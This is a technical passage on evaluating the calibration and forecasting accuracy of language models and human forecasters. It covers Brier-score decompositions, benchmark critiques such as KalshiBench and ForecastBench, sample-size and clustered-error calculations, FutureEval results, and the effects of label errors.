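Pooling can also hide a forecaster's miscalibration. The model from the first section, which gives every answer 80% confidence but is right on 95% of chemistry questions and 65% of history questions, looks perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two.

Murphy's decomposition gives this model a reliability term of zero, a resolution term of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. If the model's stated confidence were 95% for chemistry and 65% for history, its resolution term would rise to 0.0225 and its Brier score would improve to 0.1375. In the pooled data, the miscalibration within each subject appears only as a lack of resolution. A correction based only on stated confidence can't fix this, because every answer has the same confidence, but one that also uses the subject can. This is an exception to the rule that statistical correction can't improve resolution.

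*Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a family of small models that choose between listed options and give each a probability, and tests them on more than 300,000 questions in four domains. The pooled ECE was just 0.28%, but within the individual domains it ranged from 1.1% to 4.0%, because errors in opposite directions cancelled when the domains were pooled. Law and finance together make up less than 3% of the questions, so most of the cancelling must have been between medicine and general knowledge. A hospital that relied on the pooled figure would have underestimated the model's calibration error on medical questions.

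Analysts can only check groups they have thought of. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for groups that nobody has labelled. They define miscalibration for each question $x$, rather than for each level of confidence, as

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

where $f(X)$ is the model's confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. A negative value means that the model is overconfident on questions like $x$.

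A single right or wrong answer gives very little information about $\delta$, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small neural network to place questions with similar errors close together, and then average the errors among neighbours. The training penalises neighbourhoods with too few questions, because otherwise the network could put every question in its own neighbourhood and the averages would only reproduce the luck of individual answers.

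They first tried the method on artificial data with three hidden clusters. Answers with 50% confidence were right about 27% of the time in one cluster, 50% in another and 73% in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates of the errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. They then applied it to twelve language models on four benchmarks. Hidden differences of this kind were common, but some models were miscalibrated in much the same way throughout a benchmark. Where the differences were large, adjusting confidence by neighbourhood reduced the error in the worst regions more reliably than standard corrections that use confidence alone.

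### Mixed forecasting tournaments

The base rate in a forecasting tournament can depend on arbitrary choices of wording. "Will the president stay in office?" and "Will the president leave office?" are the same question, but one resolves "yes" when the other resolves "no".

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of 100 events, and 90 of them happen. Her Brier score and the uncertainty term are both 0.09, so her skill score is zero. Suppose instead that the organisers had worded half the questions the other way round. She would give 10% to those, and her Brier score would still be 0.09. But the base rate would be 50%, which would raise her skill score to 0.64, the same as for the two islands.

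Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, deal with this by shuffling. They put each question's possible answers in a random order, calculate Murphy's terms, repeat this many times and average the results. They also allow for forecasts with different weights:

$$\text{BS}_w = \sum_m \bar d_m(1-\bar d_m) + \sum_k w_k \sum_m (f_{km} - \bar d_{km})^2 - \sum_k w_k \sum_m (\bar d_{km} - \bar d_m)^2$$

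The three parts are uncertainty, miscalibration and Murphy's resolution term, in that order. The index $m$ is an answer's position in the shuffled list, $k$ is a group of similar forecasts with total weight $w_k$, $f_{km}$ is the probability those forecasts give to answer $m$, and $\bar d_{km}$ is how often answer $m$ was correct in that group. The same frequency over all the forecasts is $\bar d_m$. Shorter answer lists get dummy answers with a probability of zero to match the length of the longest list.

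They applied this to four forecasting systems from a US intelligence tournament. Each system updated its forecasts daily on 76 questions, which stayed open for an average of 118 days. The weights made each question count equally, however long it was open. The scores below are on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2 and were calculated from forecasts rounded to the nearest 10%.

| System | Miscalibration | Murphy's resolution term | Uncertainty | Brier score |
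|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.769 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.769 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.769 | 0.334 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.553 | 0.769 | 0.351 |

System 1 was the best at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but the worst calibrated. System 4 was the opposite, and had nearly the same Brier score. By Zhu and Ebert's rule, System 1 is the more promising of the two, because a statistical correction might remove much of its miscalibration.

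Shuffling makes the terms independent of the wording, but it produces an artificial base rate, which is always close to 50% when there are two possible answers. The forecaster who gives 90% to every favourite would get a resolution term of 0.16 for knowing that favourites usually win. The term can still be used to compare systems that answered the same questions, but it doesn't show how much they know beyond the base rates. Merkle and Hartman mention another option, rewording every question to ask whether the status quo will change. This gives the base rate a real meaning, but some questions, such as which range a share index will end up in, have no obvious status quo.

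### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) compared five language models with the base rate. The test, KalshiBench, has 300 yes-or-no questions from the US prediction market Kalshi, all of which closed after the models' stated training cutoffs. Of these, 40% resolved "yes", so forecasting 40% for every question would get a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, a skill score of 0.057. The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433. Nel concludes that most of the models give probabilities "worse than uninformed guessing".

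The published data suggest a different explanation. Each model was prompted to answer "yes" or "no", and then to give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". A model that was sure the answer was "no" should have given a low number.

| Model | Questions it answered "yes" | Questions with a "yes" probability of 50% or more | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.057 |
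| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | −0.407 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | −0.437 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | −0.446 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | −0.799 |

On at least 230 questions, GPT-5.2 answered "no" while supposedly giving "yes" a probability of 50% or more. Much more likely, the probability was the model's confidence in "no", and the scoring treated it as confidence in "yes". The other three models with negative skill show the same mismatch, but Claude Opus 4.5 hardly does.

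If all the numbers GPT-5.2 gave were confidence in its own answers, its Brier score would be about 0.24 instead of 0.433, by a rough calculation from the published averages. That is about the same as the score from always predicting the base rate. The model would still be overconfident by 15 points, because its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy was 65%. KalshiBench is therefore decent evidence of overconfidence, but it isn't good evidence that four of the five models do far worse than the base rate.

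Even the positive result for Claude depends on the reference. Among the categories with at least 20 questions, the share of "yes" outcomes ranged from 21% for elections to 60% for questions about companies. Someone who answered every question with the exact "yes" rate for its category would have scored 0.224, slightly better than Claude. This standard is harsh because those rates come from the answers. Splitting 300 questions into 13 categories would improve the reference by about 0.010 by chance alone, and the actual improvement was 0.016. Still, Claude's skill score is only 0.057, so knowing roughly how often each kind of event happens could account for a good part of it.

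### The Polymarket study

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* uses a larger sample of about 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025. Always stating the base rate would score 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which gives them skill scores of 0.11 to 0.15. The larger of two Qwen models scored 0.210, too close to the base-rate score to tell the two apart, and the smaller one scored 0.234, which is worse than the base rate.

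The study also gives Murphy's terms for Claude Opus, on these questions and on a similar number that resolved before 2025:

| | Resolved before 2025 | Resolved after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability term | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Murphy's resolution term | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |
| Brier skill score | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Opus had a better Brier score on the newer questions, but the uncertainty term fell by more than the Brier score did, and the skill score went down slightly. Opus was better calibrated on them but worse at telling the events apart, and these changes nearly cancelled out.

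The study also finds that Brier scores vary much more between topics than between Claude models, and concludes that the topic matters more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports. But if about 15% of the weather questions resolved "yes", someone who forecast 15% for every one of them would also score about 0.126. Without a base rate for each topic, the scores don't show whether Sonnet is good at forecasting the weather.

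Comparing models on the same topic avoids this problem. On the weather questions, Sonnet 4.5 did far better than the smaller Qwen model, which scored 0.210. On 34 geopolitics questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. The choice of model can therefore matter a lot within a topic, though 34 questions is a small sample.

The overall skill scores of 0.11 to 0.15 use one base rate for all nine topics. As on the two islands, some of that skill may come from knowing that certain kinds of event rarely happen.

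### Questions vary more than models

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven language models 40 questions from Manifold, with background briefings. They estimated that differences between the questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores, and differences between the models for 0.5%. The rest came from models doing better or worse on particular questions, and from noise.

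The 85.2% includes luck as well as differences in difficulty and base rate. If seven models all give an event a 70% chance, they all score 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Across many such questions, all the variance in scores would come from the questions, even though they were equally hard. The 85.2% also doesn't mean that all models are equally good. The seven models were all fairly strong, and a wider range of ability would have increased the models' share.

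Jenkins and Cardei warn that seven models are barely enough to estimate the models' share of the variance. They repeated the analysis on two other sets of 40 questions, using briefings whose author knew the outcomes. On a set from ForecastBench, the questions accounted for 77% of the variance and the models for 3.2%. On a set about armed conflict, the figures were 61% and 7.5%. The split depends on the question set, but the questions accounted for far more of the variance than the models in every analysis.

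Most of this variation cancels out of the comparison only when every model answers the same questions. If the 85.2% and 0.5% figures are accurate, models that answer different questions would each need about 170 randomly chosen ones just to bring the variance from question choice down to the variance between models.

### What ForecastBench asked about

The mix of topics in a benchmark often depends on where its designers could find questions. Paleka and colleagues reproduce the counts from an early version of ForecastBench, which had 6,402 questions in its bank. Just over half of them, 3,220, came from ACLED, a database of armed conflicts. Most of these followed a few templates, such as whether the number of conflict events in a country would increase. Another 509 came from Yahoo's financial data. Only 98 were about the environment and energy, and 297 were about health and biology.

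The questions from prediction markets were also unevenly spread across topics. Sports accounted for 468 of the 914 from Polymarket, because its users like to bet on sports. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found a similar imbalance in tests of knowledge. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, gives biology so much weight that a model strong in biology can outscore one that is better at science overall.

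The question bank's proportions may differ from those of the tests, since ForecastBench takes half of its test questions from markets and forecasting sites. But pooling templated questions with market questions can by itself produce a positive skill score. Suppose that a test has equal numbers of each, and that 5% of the templated questions and 40% of the market questions resolve "yes". A forecaster who knows only those two rates, and gives each question the rate for its kind, has a Brier score of 0.144 and a pooled skill score of 0.18, which is higher than any of the Claude models achieved on Polymarket. ForecastBench now adjusts its scores for the difficulty of each question and reports separate results for the two kinds.

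## How many questions are needed and why related questions count for less

A question set with the right mix of topics can still mislead if it is too small. By chance, the share of events that happen will differ from the stated probability, and ECE counts a difference in either direction as error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore nearly always looks somewhat miscalibrated on a small set.

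Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, and 70% is exactly right for all of them. On average 14 will happen, but 12 and 16 are both common results, and each is a gap of 10 points. For $n$ events with probability $p$, the average size of the gap is roughly

$$\text{expected gap} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

This is the standard deviation of the observed share, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, multiplied by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ (about 0.8), because a normally distributed quantity is on average 0.8 standard deviations from its mean.

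| Number of 70% forecasts | Expected gap for a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8.2 points |
| 100 | 3.7 points |
| 500 | 1.6 points |
| 2,000 | 0.8 points |

ECE is an average of such gaps. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 200 questions and spreads her probabilities evenly over ten bins, her ECE will be about 0.07. With 2,000 questions it will still be about 0.02.

This bias is largest for the best-calibrated models. In a bin of 20 answers with 70% confidence, the average measured gap between confidence and accuracy is 8 points if the model's true accuracy on such questions is 70%, 9 points if it is 65%, and 20 points if it is 50%. A small test can therefore reveal that a model is badly overconfident, but it can hardly distinguish a well-calibrated model from a perfectly calibrated one.

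Measured overconfidence doesn't have this bias, because positive and negative errors cancel, but it is still noisy. If a model gets about 80% of answers right, a test needs about 500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence of 5 points. On the 200 questions of *Confidence Bench*, the ECEs of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed by only 0.03, or 3 points. Accuracy on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could easily explain the difference.

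### The number and placement of bins

More bins mean fewer answers in each, and so more noise. For the perfect forecaster with 200 questions, ECE would be about 0.05 with five bins, 0.07 with ten and 0.10 with twenty.

Fewer bins can hide real errors, though. Suppose a model is 82% confident in half its answers and gets 75% of them right, and is 88% confident in the other half and gets 95% right. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 85% puts each half of the answers in its own bin, with a 7-point gap between confidence and accuracy, and ECE is 0.07.

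The position of the boundaries also matters because many language models state confidence between 80% and 100% most of the time. Bins of equal width then put most answers into one or two bins and leave a handful in each of the others. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this, but at low confidence, where answers are sparse, they may group a 20% answer with a 60% one.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, show how unstable the result can be. They drew the reliability diagram for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams look drastically different. The one with 10 bins has a sharp spike near 25%, which comes from a bin with few forecasts.

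For forecasts that can take any value, the best number of bins grows only with the cube root of the number of questions, so doubling the bins requires eight times as many questions.

### Consistency bars

One remedy is to add bars to the diagram that show how far each point could stray by chance. Bröcker and Smith (2006) introduced these consistency bars in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*. The analyst keeps the forecaster's stated probabilities and simulates new outcomes many times, giving an event with a 70% forecast a 70% chance of happening each time. Each simulation produces a diagram for a forecaster who is calibrated by construction. The bar for each bin covers the middle 90% of the simulated frequencies.

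For 20 forecasts of 70%, the bar runs from 55% to 85%. If 12 of the 20 events happen, the point falls at 60%, well inside the bar, so the 10-point gap is no evidence of miscalibration. For 2,000 forecasts, the bar runs from about 68% to 72%, and a point at 60% would be far outside it.

In a diagram with ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 65% chance of at least one point falling outside its 90% bar. One point just outside is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, but several on the same side are much stronger evidence.

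Consistency bars are centred on the diagonal because they are calculated on the assumption that the forecaster is calibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues also describe confidence bands, which are centred on the observed frequencies and show a plausible range for the true ones. Consistency bars are useful for checking whether there is any miscalibration, and confidence bands for judging how large it could be. If a confidence band is wide, the forecaster could still be seriously miscalibrated even though the band includes the diagonal.

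The same simulation works for ECE. If a model's ECE is 0.08, and simulated forecasters with the same stated probabilities mostly score between 0.05 and 0.10, then 0.08 is within the range expected of a perfectly calibrated model.

### Subtracting the noise

Murphy's reliability term is easier to correct than ECE because it squares the gaps. On average, chance adds the variance of the observed frequency to the squared gap, and the data provide an estimate of that variance. In 2012 the statisticians Christopher Ferro and Thomas Fricker published a corrected decomposition for weather forecasts that subtracts it:

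$$\text{corrected reliability} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left[(p_k - o_k)^2 - \frac{o_k(1-o_k)}{n_k - 1}\right]$$

The symbols are the same as in Murphy's decomposition.

If 12 of 20 events with a 70% forecast happen, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is 0.24/19, or 0.0126, so the corrected value is −0.0026. The negative value means the gap was no bigger than chance would usually make it, although a forecaster's true squared error can't be negative. Replacing negative values with zero would bring back some of the bias. If 1,200 of 2,000 such events happen, the correction is only 0.0001 and the corrected value is 0.0099.

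Murphy's resolution term is also too high in small samples, since chance makes the groups' outcomes look more different than they are. Ferro and Fricker subtract nearly the same amount from it and adjust the uncertainty term slightly so that the three parts still add up to the Brier score, which needs no correction.

Ananya Kumar, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma introduced this estimator to machine learning in 2019. They showed that the number of questions it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number needed for the uncorrected estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins. Going from 25 bins to 100 would require about twice as many questions for the corrected estimate and about four times as many for the uncorrected one.

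No equally simple subtraction exists for ECE, because it averages the size of each gap without squaring it. A common correction adds simulated random error to the observed frequencies, measures how much ECE rises, and subtracts that rise from the original ECE. In a perfectly calibrated bin, this removes only about two-fifths of the false gap, because adding noise to an already noisy frequency widens the gap by less than the original noise did. Another method subtracts the whole ECE of a simulated, perfectly calibrated forecaster, but this removes too much from a badly calibrated model's ECE because little of the model's gaps is due to chance.

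### Letting the data set the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to avoid having to choose bins. It assumes only that events with higher stated probabilities happen at least as often as events with lower ones. The procedure sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and puts each in its own group. It then merges neighboring groups whenever events happened less often in the higher group than in the lower one, until no such pairs remain.

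Suppose six forecasts are 10%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the second, fifth and sixth events happen. The frequencies start as 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second is higher than the third, so those two forecasts merge into a group with frequency 1/2. The fourth frequency is lower than 1/2, so that forecast joins the group and lowers its frequency to 1/3. The frequencies now never fall as the forecasts rise, so the merging stops. The final frequencies are 0 for the lowest forecast, 1/3 for the next three and 1 for the top two.

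The merged groups serve as the bins, and anyone with the same data will get the same bins. Miscalibration is the amount by which the Brier score would improve if we replaced each forecast with the observed frequency in its group. In this example the score would fall from 0.187 to 0.111, so the miscalibration is 0.076.

Always forecasting the base rate for Niamey would have scored 0.244. The European weather centre's forecasts, from 52 runs of its model, did worse, scoring 0.266. Their miscalibration was 0.066, so the best possible relabelling of their probabilities would have brought the score to 0.200. A purely statistical method scored 0.206, with a miscalibration of only 0.017. The weather centre's model could distinguish wet days from dry ones to some extent, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

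In simulations, the isotonic estimates were closer to the true frequencies than those from ordinary bins at every sample size tried. However, the method doesn't remove the small-sample bias. Merging groups fits the outcomes that happened to occur, so the 0.076 in the six-forecast example could come entirely from luck, and the diagram still needs consistency bands. The method also can't show a real reversal. If a model is right less often at 95% confidence than at 85%, the method merges the two levels into a flat line.

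### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

People often want to know which of two forecasters is better. This takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because surprising outcomes and hard questions then affect both scores. The number needed is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference in average score worth detecting, and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores on a single question. At the usual 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $\delta$ if it exists, $z_\beta$ is 0.84.

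Suppose the per-question difference has a standard deviation of 0.15. Detecting a Brier gap of 0.02, like the one between superforecasters and the best language model on ForecastBench in October 2025, then takes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.15^2}{0.02^2} \approx 440$$

Halving the gap to 0.01 raises the number of questions needed to about 1,770. If the forecasters answered different questions, and each forecaster's scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, detecting the gap of 0.02 would take about 1,570 questions per forecaster.

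In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the paired formula for tests of language models. In his example, detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. *Confidence Bench* and KalshiBench have far fewer questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates such calculations.

Asking a model each question several times reduces noise without requiring new questions, but only up to a limit. In another of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. The smallest difference between them that the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. It would still be 6.6 with unlimited answers, because repetition doesn't remove the noise from the choice of questions. For forecasts, repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not in the outcomes, since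 each event happens only once.

### Foresight Arena

The standard deviation of 0.15 in the last calculation depends on how much the forecasters disagree. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive the relationship for a benchmark that compares AI agents with prices on Polymarket. If the market gives an event probability $b$, the agent gives $p$ and the true probability is $q$, the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of

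$$\sigma_d = 2\,|b-p|\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

If an event has even odds and the agent disagrees with the market by 15 percentage points, the standard deviation is 0.15. If the agent copies the market, the standard deviation is zero, and the agent has no advantage over the market.

With those values, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent needs about 350 forecasts to show an advantage of 0.02 over the market, and about 1,400 to show an advantage of 0.01. The first figure is lower than 440 only because they use a one-sided test, meaning they test whether the agent is better than the market but not whether it is worse.

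Their figures for larger advantages are too optimistic. They assume a disagreement of 15 points throughout and find that 56 forecasts are enough to detect an advantage of 0.05. But if an agent's probabilities are exactly right, its expected advantage equals the average squared disagreement, which at 15 points is 0.0225. To gain 0.05, it would have to disagree with the market by about 22 points, which makes the scores noisier. By the same formula, detecting that advantage would take about 124 forecasts.

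Nechepurenko and Shuvalov planned a tournament of 50 rounds with about seven markets each, or 350 forecasts per agent, and simulated its results. The three best simulated agents were built to be better than the market, and they beat it by 0.003 to 0.005. With standard errors of about 0.0036, none of these advantages was statistically significant. Fifty rounds were enough to identify an agent that guessed at random, but not to confirm advantages this small.

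### Questions that come in groups

All these numbers are for unrelated questions, but in many tests the questions come in related groups. A reading test may have a dozen questions on one passage, and a multilingual test may have the same question in ten languages. On ForecastBench, each data question covers up to eight dates, so eight outcomes may depend on the same share price.

If each group has $m$ questions and any two scores in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of questions needed goes up by a factor of

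$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For groups of eight with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.4, so the 440 questions needed to detect a Brier difference of 0.02 become about 1,060, or 133 groups. Adding more questions to each group soon stops helping, because at this correlation the test needs nearly 90 groups however many questions each one contains.

When two forecasters answer the same questions, $\rho$ is the correlation between the differences in their scores, which may be lower than the correlation between the scores themselves. If a market crash surprises both forecasters equally, its effect cancels out in the difference between their scores. But if one of them was more pessimistic about every share, the crash shifts all the differences in the same direction.

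In real data the groups have different sizes and nobody knows the correlation in advance. Clustered standard errors estimate its effect from the scores:

$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}} = \text{SE}^2_{\text{usual}} + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{ic} - \bar{s})(s_{jc} - \bar{s})$$

Here $s_{ic}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average. If a model tends to do well on every question in some groups and badly on every one in others, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the usual standard error is right.

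Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three well-known tests. The last column converts his figures into the number of unrelated questions that would give the same precision.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
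| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a much less precise result. Miller's figures are for test scores such as accuracy, but the formula also applies to overconfidence and the Brier score, since both are averages over questions.

ECE isn't a simple average, so its standard error has to be estimated differently, such as by repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating ECE. Each resample has to draw whole groups of related questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by drawing each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones,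 and a test would need roughly three to six times as many questions to be as precise as it appears.

Foresight Arena picks markets that are heavily traded or attracting attention, and several may concern the same news story. If the seven markets in a round had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, detecting an advantage of 0.02 would take about 770 forecasts, or 110 rounds, instead of the 50 rounds needed if the markets were independent.

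### When one event decides many questions

Clustered standard errors work only if there are many groups, so they can't help when a single event decides a large part of the test. In 2023, a sensible forecaster might have given each major party an even chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on the result, including who would run government departments and which policies would change.

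Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 100 questions resolve "yes" if one candidate wins an election and "no" if the other does, and a calibrated forecaster gives each of the 40 a 50% chance. All 40 will resolve the same way, so the share that resolve "yes" will be either 0% or 100%, which is 50 points away from her forecast. The usual standard error for 40 questions is 8 points, so this gap looks like overwhelming evidence of miscalibration, even though it reflects the outcome of only one election.

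A forecaster can also exploit the situation. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system which commits to one election result, and bases all its forecasts on that guess, has a much better chance of topping the benchmark than a calibrated system has. Suppose the other 60 questions have an average Brier score of 0.15 for everyone. The overall scores are then:

| Forecast on the 40 election questions | If the guess is right | If the guess is wrong | Average |
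|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| 60% | 0.154 | 0.234 | 0.194 |
| 80% | 0.106 | 0.346 | 0.226 |
| 100% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.290 |

Honest forecasts still get the best Brier score on average, because it is a proper scoring rule. But first place in a ranking goes to the forecaster with the best score on the outcomes that actually occurred. Moving from 50% to 60% worsens the score by only 0.004 on average, and half the time it produces a lead of 0.036 over equally skilled rivals who report honestly. That lead is nearly twice the ForecastBench gap of 0.02. Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen similarly argued in 2021 that prizes for the top places in human tournaments give forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

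A model can top the table by luck without gambling on purpose. If twenty models lean slightly towards one candidate or the other for no good reason, the top-ranked model will probably be one that leaned towards the winner. The risk grows with the number of entrants, and ForecastBench ranks hundreds of forecasters.

Adding more questions about the same election would make the problem worse. A benchmark needs questions about many unrelated events. Its designers can also rescore everyone without the election questions. If the leader's advantage disappears, it came from one lucky guess or one real insight, and we can't tell which from the data.

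### FutureEval

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI forecasting systems ("bots") compete with ten professional forecasters. The design avoids several of the problems above. Both sides answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus forms a team of the ten bots that scored best on questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions.

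For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

$$100 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability for the actual outcome}}{\text{professionals' probability for it}}\right)$$

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The score measures how good the forecasts were overall, so it doesn't separate calibration from knowledge of the events.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots averaged −1.25 over 99 shared questions in the spring 2026 tournament. This is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 60% and giving it 60.8%. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The one-sided p-value was 0.247, meaning that if the teams were equally good, the professionals would do at least this well about a quarter of the time.

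The width of that interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. A test with 99 such questions can reliably detect a gap of about 5 points. Detecting a gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 tournaments that size. Even the 5-point figure assumes that the questions are unrelated. Metaculus gives lower weight to some related questions in the bots' own tournament, but all 99 shared questions counted equally.

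*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap for the summer tournament, where the bots averaged −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The spring test was one-sided, so its p-value isn't directly comparable, but the two-sided equivalent would be about 0.49. The change between the tournaments had a p-value of 0.784, so there is no sign that the bots gained on the professionals.

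The summer result is also less precise than the spring one. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring, and a 95% interval from about −6.6 to 6.1. The summer average was closer to zero, but the true gap could be larger in either direction.

About a hundred questions can be enough to detect a big change. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03 over 93 questions, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. By spring 2026 their score had improved by almost 19 points. That improvement is about four times its standard error, so luck with the questions is very unlikely to explain it.

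Individual rankings are less stable than the team scores. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, although the team result changed by only one point. The top ten bots in the spring tournament averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 on a measure that compares each forecaster with all the others. Their confidence intervals were typically about 8.5 points wide, too wide to establish which bot was best.

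A p-value of 0.935 doesn't show that the teams are equal, since a very small test would also find no significant difference. To show near-equality, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points, roughly the difference between 60% and 63%, the spring interval just fits and the summer one doesn't.

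## How ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys distort the scores

Even a large set of unrelated questions gives misleading scores if some of the recorded answers are wrong. These label errors occur when an answer key contains a mistake or a forecasting question is resolved incorrectly.

### Random label errors

Suppose that whoever records the outcomes of yes-or-no questions gets a random share $e$ of them the wrong way round. An event with true probability $p$ then appears to happen with probability

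$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p + e(1-2p)$$

The first part covers events that happened and were labeled correctly, and the second covers events that didn't happen but were labeled as if they had. The table shows how a 5% label error rate affects a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right.

| Forecast | Apparent frequency | Expected Brier score, no label errors | Expected Brier score, 5% label errors |
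|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 68.0% | 0.210 | 0.218 |
| 90% | 86.0% | 0.090 | 0.122 |
| 99% | 94.1% | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| 100% | 95.0% | 0 | 0.050 |

At the other end of the scale, events with a 1% forecast appear to happen 5.9% of the time. An overconfident forecaster produces the same pattern on a reliability diagram, so readers can't tell from the diagram alone whether the forecasts or the labels are wrong.

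If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, they add $e(1-2p)^2$ to the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast with probability $p$. This addition is zero at 50% and close to $e$ near certainty, so it grows as models improve and give more extreme probabilities. If 5% of the labels on a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong, they account for about a sixth of the apparent mistakes of a model that gets 80% of the questions right, and more than four-fifths for a model that gets 99% right.

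An analyst who knows the label error rate $e$ can calculate the true frequency $p$ from the observed frequency $p'$ as $p = (p'-e)/(1-2e)$, but the error rate is usually uncertain. Suppose a model's 99% forecasts appear to come true 92% of the time, and a check of 100 labels finds five errors. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If it is 2%, the events really happened about 94% of the time, and the model is overconfident by 5 points. If it is 8%, all the events happened, and the model is slightly underconfident.

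### Why it can pay to hedge

Label errors also give forecasters a reason to avoid extreme probabilities. If 5% of labels are wrong, someone who always knows the outcome and states 0% or 100% gets a Brier score of 0.05. Stating 5% or 95% instead would improve her score to 0.0475, and stating 10% or 90% would still give 0.05.

The incentive is stronger under the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeled outcome, so lower scores are better. A 99.9% forecast scores 0.001 if the label matches it and 6.9 if it doesn't, so a few wrong labels can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts.

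Paleka and colleagues prove that hedging pays even when near-certain events are rare. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and compare an honest forecaster with one who never goes below $t$ or above $1-t$. The best limit is

$$t^* = \frac{2e}{1+2e}$$

With 5% label errors, that means staying between 9% and 91%. In this example, the average score improves only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.545. Stating the apparent frequency $p'$ for every question would improve it slightly more, to 0.543.

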